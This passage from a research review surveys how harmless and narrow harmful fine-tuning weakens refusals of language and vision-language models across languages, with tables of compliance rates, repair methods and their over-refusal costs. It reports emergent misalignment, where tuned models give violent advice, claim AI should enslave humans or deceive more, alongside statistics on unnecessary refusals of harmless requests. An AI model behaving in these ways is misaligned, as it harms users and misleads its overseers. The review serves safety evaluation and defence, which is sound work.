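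The other studies offer less evidence about effects on other languages because they tested only languages in their training data. Dima and colleagues tested the one language they trained on, Xu and colleagues tested Tibetan and Chinese, and Atuhurra and colleagues tested the four languages in their training collection.

None of the four studies measured refusals or unsafe answers in any language. This is a serious gap for Tibetan, because the adapted model understands far more Tibetan than the original and nothing in its training data was meant to teach it to refuse in Tibetan. As with PALO in Urdu, better comprehension alone could raise the rate of unsafe answers.

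## Does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals in other languages?

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals in languages missing from the training data, sometimes even when an English test shows no change. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model. The controlled comparisons of languages before and after harmless tuning used text prompts without images, so they are only indirect evidence about vision-language models.

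*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that, in English, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat became less safe after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets of ordinary instructions. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) found that fine-tuning on harmful data in one language can also make a model less safe in others.

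### The same data in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues fine-tuned six small open models on 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the examples in English and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The researchers checked that none touched on harmful subjects. Because the examples have the same content in every language, differences between the tuned models should come from the language. Irish is an exception, because native speakers judged 17% of a sample of its translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for the other languages.

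The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune each model on each language with three random seeds, in separate runs of one and three passes over the data. Including the six original models and 27 runs at a milder setting, this gave 357 models. They tested these on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the training data. A classifier judged whether each answer, translated into English where necessary, complied with the request. The resulting compliance rate is close to what other studies call the unsafe-answer rate.

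This design has a gap for the marketplace team. A model tuned on Portuguese was tested only in Portuguese and English, so English is the only language in the main experiment used to test a model that wasn't tuned on it. Nobody tested an English-tuned model in another language, such as Tagalog.

These are the compliance rates, in percent, for the smallest model in each family before and after one pass over the data:

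| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | same |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
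| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | same |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on harmless Portuguese or Hindi data more than doubled Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful English requests. In Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi fine-tuning raised compliance in English by 16 points, four times as much as English fine-tuning did, but lowered compliance in Hindi. Qwen3-0.6B complied less often after fine-tuning in every case.

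The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters changed less overall, and not always in the same direction as the smaller models in their families. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more English requests after tuning, whatever the training language. When tested in the language it was tuned on, its compliance rose for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish but not for the other languages. Qwen3-4B generally complied with fewer English requests after tuning.

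Gemma-3-4B is the most relevant of the six models because it also accepts images, although Hawkins and colleagues tested it only with text. Fine-tuning it in English hardly changed how often it complied with harmful English requests, but fine-tuning it in Portuguese made it comply with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests. After fine-tuning in other languages, it mostly complied with fewer harmful English requests, so a team that tested only in English could conclude that the model had become safer.

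### Factors and percentage points

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in other languages usually amplifies the effect of training in English. In two thirds of cases, training in another language multiplied compliance in that language by more than English training multiplied compliance in English. But the same rise in percentage points gives a larger factor when the starting rate is lower, and the models usually complied less often outside English before training. For example, Hindi training multiplied Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Hindi by 2.5, and English training multiplied its compliance in English by 2.2, but the rise was 25 percentage points in Hindi and 35 in English. The same caution applies to Gemma-3-4B's fourfold rise in Portuguese.

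The strength of the training also matters. The main experiment used a high LoRA scaling factor (α/r = 8), and the researchers repeated some runs with α/r = 2. After Portuguese training at the lower setting, Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose by 6.6 points in English and 24.8 in Portuguese, compared with 41.8 and 42.6 at the higher setting. Milder training thus did less damage overall, but more of it was specific to Portuguese and would not show up in an English test.

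Results were similar in a smaller experiment that tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in English or Hindi at the milder setting. Compliance fell in the Qwen models and rose in Llama on English requests. This time, the rise was larger after English training than after Hindi training.

### Changes in ability do not explain the changes in safety

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models complied with more harmful requests because training had made them more capable, or with fewer because it had damaged them. They gave every model TinyMMLU, a shortened general-knowledge exam, and found no consistent link between score and compliance. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose along with its score. Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rose while its score fell, and Gemma-3-4B complied with fewer harmful requests in English although its score held steady or improved. A good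 score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

Gemma-3-1B followed about as many harmless instructions after fine-tuning as before, so its much higher compliance with harmful requests does not come from answering more of everything. Qwen3-0.6B followed fewer instructions of both kinds. The researchers suspect that the model was collapsing, in which case its 4.8% compliance in Hindi is safety-by-failure. After five passes over the data, compliance often dropped to zero, which the researchers also attribute to lost ability.

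A rise in compliance could reflect weaker refusals or better comprehension of the training language. The researchers raise the second possibility, and an exam in English can't rule it out. They also measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia text in its training language, and only Irish training changed the results consistently. Gemma-3-4B already supported Portuguese before it was trained on 1,000 examples, so better comprehension alone probably doesn't explain its fourfold rise in compliance with harmful requests. But the study doesn't separate refusals from confused answers, so the question remains open.

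Low comprehension may also explain why languages with few online resources did not show the largest rises in compliance. In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, compliance in the training language grew by larger factors for languages with more online resources (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). The other four models showed no statistically significant link, and nine languages is a small sample for such a test.

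### Tiny Aya and the languages left out of training

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested languages outside the training data. They tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual text model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese (1,800 examples in total). They ran the LoRA training with three random seeds and registered their main predictions in advance, although they already knew the results for one seed.

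The test used 291 harmful requests in each language. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, labelled each answer for safety and, separately, for refusal. "Flagged" means labelled unsafe or controversial. Changes are in percentage points, averaged over the three seeds.

| Language | Flagged before | Change | Refused before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | 71.1% | −5.3 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | 59.8% | −10.3 |
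| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | 66.3% | −8.1 |
| Swahili (untrained) | 6.2% | +0.3 | 50.9% | −9.3 |

The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged as unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, which is 11.8 points more than the rise in English (95% interval 6.8 to 16.7). The small rises in English and Swahili could be due to chance, although English refusals did weaken. Native Korean readers from outside the team confirmed that unsafe answers had become more common, but put the increase at roughly 40% to 75% of what the guard measured.

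One might blame the Korean training examples, and 7 of 30 had indeed failed a spot check. Nikkumbh and colleagues therefore trained without them:

| Training data | Rise in flagged Korean answers, in points |
|---|---|
| English, Korean and Chinese (1,800 examples) | 12.7 |
| English and Chinese (1,747) | 13.2 |
| English only (600) | 8.0 |
| Chinese only (600) | 11.6 |
| Korean only (600) | 11.2 |

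The English-only run is the closest match to the marketplace case. Flagged answers rose by 8 points in Korean, which was not in the training data, but by less than half a point in English, so a team that tested only in English would have found almost no change.

Languages other than Korean are also affected. With the original mix of three training languages, flagged answers rose by 11.7 points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, none of which was in the training data. The ranking of languages depends partly on the test. On a different set of 200 harmful requests, the rise was about as large in Chinese (11.8 points) as in Korean (10.5), while English and Swahili again showed no clear change.

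The rise in Korean also appeared with another set of training data and with a regional version of Tiny Aya. In Granite 4.1, a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM, the share of Korean answers that were flagged rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, with no detected change in English. Only two of four human readers found an increase in unsafe answers from Granite, so the researchers call the increase likely but not established.

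Larger models can change in similar ways. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained two text models with 8 billion parameters on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in one language at a time, then tested them in that language. Qwen3-8B's unsafe-answer rate rose from 10.7% to 44.6% in Korean, but only from 32.0% to 36.8% in Bengali and from 50.0% to 52.8% in Telugu. The rise in Korean was almost the same when a second judge model was used. Llama 3.1 8B also changed most in Korean, but they used a learning rate six times as high for Korean as for Bengali and Telugu, so that comparison is weaker evidence of a difference between languages.

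### Fewer refusals in Swahili but no more flagged answers

Tiny Aya's refusal rate for harmful Swahili requests fell by 9.3 percentage points after tuning, about as much as in Korean, but flagged answers hardly increased. Before tuning, the model refused about 51% of these requests and gave flagged answers to 6%. The share of responses that were neither refusals nor flagged answers rose from about 43% to about 52%.

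Some of these replies may be harmless answers and others misunderstandings, as with the Qwen3-VL replies that were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Some may be harmful answers that the guard missed, since its labels matched the researchers' poorly in Swahili.

The last possibility has some support. Nikkumbh and colleagues took the Swahili answers that the guard had passed, translated them into English and had the guard judge them again. It flagged 17.9% of the answers from before tuning and between 25% and 29% of those from after. Nobody checked the translations, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, the marketplace team should not take an unchanged unsafe-answer rate in Swahili as a sign that its model refuses as reliably as before.

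Across the six other languages tested, refusals fell by 4.9 points on average but rose slightly in Arabic and Bengali. The researchers also detected no fall in Swahili when they trained on 519 examples written or edited by people.

### Training that improved its own task

Fine-tuning on the 1,800 instructions made Tiny Aya worse at following instructions. Its score from a judge model dropped from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale of 1 to 7. The weaker refusals might therefore have been part of general damage from a poor training run.

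To test this, Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model on a task it could learn, summarising a news article in one sentence, with 400 examples each in English, Korean and Chinese. Training raised its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, by 8.2 points. The share of Korean answers to harmful requests that were flagged still rose by 4.5 points. Changes in English, Chinese and Swahili were too small to detect.

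General damage is still part of the explanation, because the instruction score fell by 0.45 in this run too. Part of the gain in ROUGE-L came from format, as the summaries shrank from about 150 characters to 70. But performance on a narrow task can clearly improve while refusals weaken in one of the languages. A marketplace team that tracked only its accuracy on product questions would not notice the change in refusals. Experiments that applied only a fraction of the weight changes suggest that the rise is not due entirely to lost ability.

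Shortening the instruction training did not reduce the rise in flagged answers. When the number of passes was halved, flagged Korean answers rose by 21 points instead of 14, and flagged English answers rose as well. When the number was doubled, the Korean rise was 11 points. Each setting was run with only one seed, so these differences don't establish a reliable trend.

### Two repairs and what they cost

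The simplest repair is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples made models safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests, a problem it called exaggerated safety. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 refusals from the original Tiny Aya model in English, Korean and Chinese, and added each one to the training data either once or five times.

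They compared this with SafeGrad, a method that Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, designed for training data that contains harmful examples. At each training step, SafeGrad computes two gradients, which give the direction of change in the weights for two different goals. One, g_user, serves the user's task. The other, g_align, keeps the model's output probabilities on a set of harmful requests close to those of the original model, which refuses them. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

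g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_user = (2, −1) and g_align = (0, 1). The dot product is −1, so the gradients conflict and SafeGrad changes the task gradient to g′_user = (2, 0). The task still updates the first weight but no longer pushes the second against g_align. The full update is g′_user + ρg_align, where ρ sets how strongly the refusals count. If the gradients don't conflict, SafeGrad leaves the task gradient unchanged.

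The table gives averages over two seeds. The harmless requests were worded to look dangerous, so the models would refuse ordinary customers less often than they refused these requests.

| Training | Flagged Korean answers | Harmless English requests refused | Harmless Korean requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Plain LoRA | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
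| Refusals added once | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Refusals added five times | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% |

Training with five copies of each refusal brought the share of flagged Korean answers almost back to its original level, 2.7 percentage points lower than with SafeGrad. But the model also refused 5.2 percentage points more of the harmless English requests than it did with SafeGrad. Using a single copy of each refusal led to about as many unnecessary refusals in English and did no better than SafeGrad in Korean. The right repair for the marketplace depends on how much harm an unnecessary refusal does to its business.

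The gap between the repairs may be smaller than it looks, because nobody read the repaired models' answers and the guard may respond to the explicit refusal phrases that mixing teaches. The refusal examples also came from the same benchmark as the test requests, though both repairs reduced flagged Korean answers on the second benchmark too. In the summarisation run, adding the refusals five times lowered flagged Korean answers by 5.6 points compared with plain training and did not hurt the summaries, but over-refusal in English was 9.5 points higher than in the original model.

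When harmful examples made up a quarter of the training data, Yi and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 37.5% of harmful requests after mixing in safety examples, compared with 4.2% after SafeGrad. On harmless data, they found almost no conflict between the two gradients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. SafeGrad then has little to remove, so its benefit for Tiny Aya may come mainly from the added term for refusals.

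Safety examples can restore refusals in languages they don't include, but a team can't assume that they will. SafeGrad raised Tiny Aya's Swahili refusals to 4.6 points above the original level, although none of the 47 refusals it used was in Swahili. Shin and Hwang mixed 2,000 English safety examples into the Swahili training data for two other models. Llama 3.1 8B then gave unsafe answers in Swahili 42.6% of the time, compared with 58.5% without them. For Qwen3-8B the examples made almost no difference (73.0% compared with 73.4%).

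### From text to images

Harmless training can also weaken refusals when requests come with images. In *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) gave an early-stage version of LLaVA 1.5 safety training, then tuned it with LoRA on six harmless visual tasks, one after another, including driving scenes, image classification and reading text in photos. Its average unsafe-answer rate rose from 2.9% to 42.6%. On a subset that pairs harmless images with harmful instructions, the rate rose from 0.2% to 76.9%.

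The starting model was unusual, however, because it could answer almost none of the questions about text in photos before the task training. Some of its initial safety may therefore have come from how little it could do. The researchers also trained it on six tasks in a row, which is more than the marketplace plans, and did not compare languages. Their repair method, which restores the earlier values of selected weights after each task, kept the average rate at 4.8%.

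Refusals of harmful requests with and without images are at least related. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open vision-language models on the same harmful requests, with and without pictures, in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of the requests as plain text, 98.5% with a blank image and 98.1% with a harmful one. When the researchers disabled a small set of neurons identified from text prompts, refusals fell under every image condition. Training that weakens text refusals is therefore likely to weaken refusals of harmful text sent with a photo.

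The size of the change could still differ a lot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the requests without a picture but 76.9% with a harmful picture, whereas Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any picture than without one.

Audio results are another reason not to assume that numbers measured with one kind of input hold for another. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless recordings and then tested them with spoken harmful requests. Training on a random half of one data set raised the unsafe-answer rate from 0.2% to 12.3% in Qwen2.5-Omni but lowered it from 4.6% to 2.9% in Kimi-Audio. Training on recordings chosen because their words resembled harmful requests raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 87%.

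Repairs may also have worse side effects with images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training raised refusals of harmless image requests from 15.3% to 24.7%. It also cites an earlier result in which training on another safety data set raised such refusals in a Qwen3-VL model from 21% to 95%. We therefore can't use the side effects seen in Tiny Aya on text to predict those in a vision-language model.

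The text studies give the marketplace team good reason to retest refusals in Swahili after training on English product questions. They don't show how large a change to expect, since both the size of the effect and the ranking of languages varied even among text models. A text test could also miss a change in refusals, especially when the harm appears only in the picture. When Li and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the lowest rate, although it had refused 79% of the harmful requests in plain text.

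## What does narrow harmful data do to a vision-language model?

Harmful training data can weaken a model's refusals. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer may also start giving bad answers to harmless questions on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this second effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want.

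The best-known example comes from a text experiment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Training on secure code had no such effect, nor did training on the same flawed code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it.

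The models trained on flawed code usually still refused openly harmful requests. A marketplace team that checked only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment. To detect it, the team would also have to read the model's answers to harmless questions.

### Stereotyped answers about faces

Gulati and Raval (2026) ran the closest test on a vision-language model in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, the same model that Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless text.

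Their training set has about 1,800 photos of faces, each with a leading question about the person, such as whether a teenager is already involved in street crime. Other AI models wrote the questions and answers. The harmful answers agree with what the question implies and justify it with a racial stereotype. The researchers also had safe answers that decline to judge people by their looks. They trained Gemma with LoRA for one pass over 1,500 examples, at ranks from 8 to 256. Unlike most projects described so far, this one adapted the vision encoder as well as the backbone.

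They then tested the models on two sets of questions unrelated to the training subject:

- 250 questions about everyday photos, taken from LLaVA's training data.
- 150 text questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

Each model answered every question three times. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100 (extreme misalignment), and the researchers kept the highest of the three scores for each question. A model's result is the average of these highest scores, so a result of 70 does not mean that 70% of its answers were misaligned.

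At rank 128, the tuned model scored 70.71 on the questions with photos and 41.19 on the text questions. The original model scored 1.37 with photos. At rank 8, the smallest update tested, the tuned model scored 39.12 with photos but only 1.19 on text, about as low as an untuned model. Testing with only the text questions would therefore have missed the change in the rank-8 model.

Keeping the worst of three answers raises the scores. If each answer had a 30% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer in three would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Averaging the three answers instead lowers the rank-128 model's score with photos from 70.71 to 55.23. Photos still produced higher scores than text at every rank, so keeping the worst answer does not explain the gap between them.

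### Why the scores were higher with photos

The two test sets contain different questions, so the photos may not explain the gap. Questions about people in everyday photos may give a model more chances to make a nasty remark than questions on general knowledge. A fair comparison would use the same question with the photo, with a written description of the photo, and with a blank image.

The resemblance between the tests and the training data is another likely cause. Every training example and every question in the first test set included a photo. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment was stronger when a test question resembled the training data in format. For instance, their code-trained models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured the resemblance inside the model before training,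 as the distance between its representation of a test prompt and the centre of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between this distance and later misalignment was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to produce more misaligned answers.

Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's subject from its task and found that misalignment spreads more to prompts with the same task as the training data. If this holds for images, training on bad answers about product photos would most damage the model's answers to other questions about photos, including photos of things the shop does not sell. A model trained only on harmful text might show the reverse, with more misalignment in text tests than in image tests. Tests should therefore use both the kind of input the model was trained on and the kind its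 users will send, which for the marketplace are both photos.

The judge may also have widened the gap. Its instructions list misdescribing a picture, an error that can't occur on text questions, as a possible sign of misalignment, and tell it to choose the higher score when in doubt. In one published example, a tuned model responded to a photo by describing an invented skydiving scene, and the judge gave it 95. This error may only show that training had damaged the model's ability to read pictures, which is plausible because the training also changed the vision encoder.

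### How much harmful data it takes

Gulati and Raval also mixed harmful and harmless examples in different proportions. They report that a set with only 10% harmful examples raised the score with photos to 39.12, more than half the score from fully harmful data. This would matter a lot to a marketplace that trains on old customer chats, where a small share of rude or prejudiced replies could easily remain in the data.

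The figure is doubtful, however, because the paper reports the same score and margin (±1.51) for the model trained at rank 8 on fully harmful data. According to the paper, the other experiments used rank 128, so these should be two different models, and their scores and margins would rarely both match to the second decimal. One of the figures is probably a copying error, but the paper offers no way to tell which. If the rank-8 figure is wrong, the contrast between 39.12 and 1.19 is unsupported. The comparison at rank 128 does not depend on either figure.

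The experiment also lacks a model trained only on the safe answers to the same questions, so we cannot tell how much of the rise comes from the stereotypes and how much from this kind of fine-tuning in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained text models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, using the most upvoted answers in one run and the most downvoted in another. Even the upvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers did so more.

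### Structure inside the model and attempts at repair

Gulati and Raval recorded the tuned model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and found that 10 directions accounted for 60% to 70% of their variance. They conclude that the misalignment has few dimensions, in which case developers might be able to remove it without damaging much else. But they didn't analyse the original model's activations, which might be just as concentrated. If so, the concentration is a general property of Gemma and not an effect of the harmful training.

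Their steering experiment is more informative because it intervenes in the model. They averaged the difference between the tuned and original models' activations over a set of prompts, which gives a vector c for a chosen layer. While the tuned model was answering, they subtracted a multiple of this vector:

h′ = h − βc

Here h is the layer's usual activation and β sets the strength. At layer 20, a strength of 1.7 lowered the score with photos from 70.71 to 50.36. Steering in the opposite direction (β = −0.5) raised it to 79.17. At layer 25, a strength of 1.1 lowered the score to about 55, but at 1.7 it was 69.09, probably because the answers were becoming less coherent. The vector evidently captures something that affects the score, but it contains everything that changed on average, including style and any loss of visual ability.

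Retraining on harmless data worked better. About 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79, reversing 43% of the rise from the original 1.37. The model's makers would probably still not want to release it. In one example, the retrained model made a judgmental, stereotyped comment about a photo.

Results from text models raise doubts about what such a recovery means. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Gulati and Raval took their harmless examples from a different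 data set, so part of the improvement they found could also come from a change in the style or length of the answers.

### Disagreement about how common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the flawed-code result on GPT-4o but found it in few open models. They trained 12 open text models on flawed code and on secure code, with two random seeds, and counted only the difference in misalignment between the flawed-code and secure-code versions. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. On that evidence, a 4-billion-parameter model such as Gemma-3-4B should hardly be affected.

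The type of data explains part of the conflict. Flawed code has little to do with ordinary questions, while racial stereotypes are one of the things Gulati and Raval use their judge to detect. Betley and colleagues cite other work in which bad medical advice and similar data misaligned models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. But Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size when they trained on medical data, so the role of size remains unsettled.

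They also argue that the damage comes from training for too long. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the trained skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, because misalignment in their Qwen model kept growing along with performance on the task. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted its training data better, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not much reduce misalignment for the same fit. Early stopping still seems worth trying, but a team can only find a safe stopping point by testing several saved versions of its model on harmless questions.

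### What a single score leaves out

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many misalignment studies draw stronger conclusions than their data sets and experimental designs can support. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a benchmark designed to address such weaknesses. It scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, leaves out test questions on the subject of the training data, and tracks whether the model stays capable and coherent. For 12 of the 13 harmful data sets, the researchers also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts.

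For each behaviour, they express the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rate that rises from 20% to 40% gives Δ = 0.25, because it has used up a quarter of the remaining 80 points. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-4B, tested on text and averaged over the harmful data sets:

| Behaviour | Δ |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.583 |
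| Hallucination | 0.271 |
| Discrimination | 0.224 |
| Dangerous content | 0.105 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs) | 0.005 |
| Average of all eight behaviours | 0.217 |

Deception rose sharply while sycophancy hardly changed, a difference the average hides. Gemma also lost 5.85 points on ability tests, and its rate of coherent answers fell by about 17 points. Domingues and colleagues exclude incoherent answers before they count misaligned ones, whereas Gulati and Raval did not score coherence separately. Their figure of 70.71 may therefore mix prejudice, invented details and confusion in unknown proportions.

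Lost ability can't explain all of the change, though. The controls in EMERGE showed almost no shift, which suggests that the harmful answers caused most of the change, rather than fine-tuning itself. Gemma's refusal rate also rose slightly after training, by 3.8 points on average, even as its other behaviour got worse, so a rise in refusals doesn't rule out emergent misalignment.

Newer models may be less susceptible. The average shift was only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. LoRA left an important part of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its result. Each model had only one training run per data set, and the tests used no images.

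### The missing comparison between languages

Gulati and Raval did not vary the language, so the marketplace team can't infer from their results whether the same damage would appear in Swahili. The nearest evidence comes from text models. In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, Tiny Aya models trained on harmful English data showed misalignment in all eight languages tested, including Hausa and Yoruba, but to different degrees.

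A direct test could use the same kind of checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and change only the language of the questions. It would need the original Gemma, the version trained on the stereotyped English answers, and a version trained on safe English answers to the same questions. All three would answer questions about the same everyday photos in English, Swahili and several other languages, with native speakers checking the translations. Repeating the questions with a written description in place of each photo would show whether the gap between images and text also depends on the language.

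The quantity of interest is like the change relative to English, but with the safe version as the baseline instead of the original model:

Extra effect in Swahili = (harmful − safe, in Swahili) − (harmful − safe, in English)

"Harmful" and "safe" stand for the scores of the models trained on those answers. In a made-up example, the model trained on harmful answers scores 70 in English and 60 in Swahili, and the model trained on safe answers scores 10 and 25. Training on harmful answers rather than safe ones therefore adds 60 points in English but only 35 in Swahili, so the extra effect in Swahili is −25. Without the safe model's scores, the two languages would look almost equally affected.

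Such a test would have to score misalignment, coherence and the accuracy of the image description separately. PALO's nonsensical Urdu replies counted as safe, but Gulati and Raval's judge could do the opposite and mistake a confused Swahili description of a photo for misalignment.

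## Why does training in one language change behaviour in another?

Five explanations have some experimental support, and more than one may be right. Most of the evidence comes from text models. Only one explanation, that some layers handle particular languages, has been tested directly by fine-tuning vision-language models.

| Explanation | What it would mean for the marketplace | Models in the main experiment |
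|---|---|---|
| Languages share internal representations | Training on English answers also changes how the model processes Swahili | Text |
| Some layers handle particular languages | The effect on Swahili depends on which layers the training changes | Vision-language |
| Safety depends on several layers, which differ between languages | Refusals can weaken in Swahili while they hold in English | Text |
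| The model learns an answer format | Swahili accuracy can rise although the model's Swahili is no better | Text |
| The model forgets what the training data leaves out | More English data does more damage to Swahili | Text |

### Shared representations

A language backbone processes text in a stack of layers. If an English request and its Swahili translation produce similar activations in those layers, an update that changes the response to one will tend to change the response to the other.

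Refusals in text models fit this account. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that refusal directions, which are directions in a model's activations that capture its tendency to refuse, were roughly parallel across languages. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* found that harmful training in one language affected the safety-related parameters of other languages more than it affected other parameters.

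Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found limits to this sharing when she added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the comparison, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen text model. Refusal directions from languages with good or partial safety alignment worked broadly in other languages. Those from the worst-aligned languages did not reliably change refusals in any language. Changes made in English could still affect the worst-aligned languages, because the directions that failed were the ones taken from those languages.

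Vision-language models also seem to share only part of their computation across languages. Chakraborty and colleagues found that when the text and question came from different language families or scripts, the computation linking objects to attributes moved to later layers and had less influence on the answer. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared activations for the same question about the same picture across 45 language pairs. A steering method made the activations more similar, mainly in layers 14 to 27. But the method acts mainly on those layers, so this is weak evidence that activations for different languages naturally converge there.

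### Internal drift and its uneven effects

Hawkins and colleagues measured how harmless fine-tuning moved the boundary between harmful and harmless requests inside their six text models. For each layer, they computed

v = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts

Δv = v after training − v before training

They used 44 prompts of each kind, all in English, and took the measurements about 80% of the way through the layers. They then reduced Δv to two dimensions and defined drift as the length of the reduced vector.

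Training on Hindi or Portuguese also moved this English boundary, as shared representations would predict. The link between drift and behaviour differed between models:

| Models | After a small drift | After a larger drift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 and 3 billion parameters | Largest rises in compliance with harmful requests | Refusals recover |
| Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B | More refusals | Compliance returns towards its original level |
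| Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern |

In five of the six models, training in English caused the largest drift but often changed compliance the least. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small drift leaves a model in an uncertain state, in which Llama models comply and the larger Gemma and Qwen models refuse.

The pattern may have a simpler explanation. Each model contributes only nine points, one per training language, and the English point usually combines the largest drift with little change in behaviour. That point alone could produce much of the pattern. English training is also likely to have the greatest effect on how a model processes English prompts. The length of a drift doesn't measure its direction, so two drifts of equal length could have opposite effects. A marketplace team therefore can't treat a small drift as a sign that refusals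 are intact.

Nikkumbh and colleagues found that after harmless training of Tiny Aya, Korean and English prompts had moved almost equally far along the original model's refusal direction. The shift was about 3.5 units, with a difference of 0.08 between the languages. Yet flagged answers rose far more in Korean than in English, so a shared shift can't explain the uneven behaviour by itself.

The same shift may matter more in languages where refusals were weaker before training. In an invented example, a model refuses any request that lies above 10 on the refusal direction. A typical English request lies at 15 and a Korean one at 12. A downward shift of 3.5 takes them to 11.5 and 8.5, so the model still refuses in English but now answers in Korean. Before training, Tiny Aya did refuse less often in Korean than in English. But it refused even less often in Swahili, where refusals then fell but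 flagged answers hardly rose, so starting levels can't be the full explanation either.

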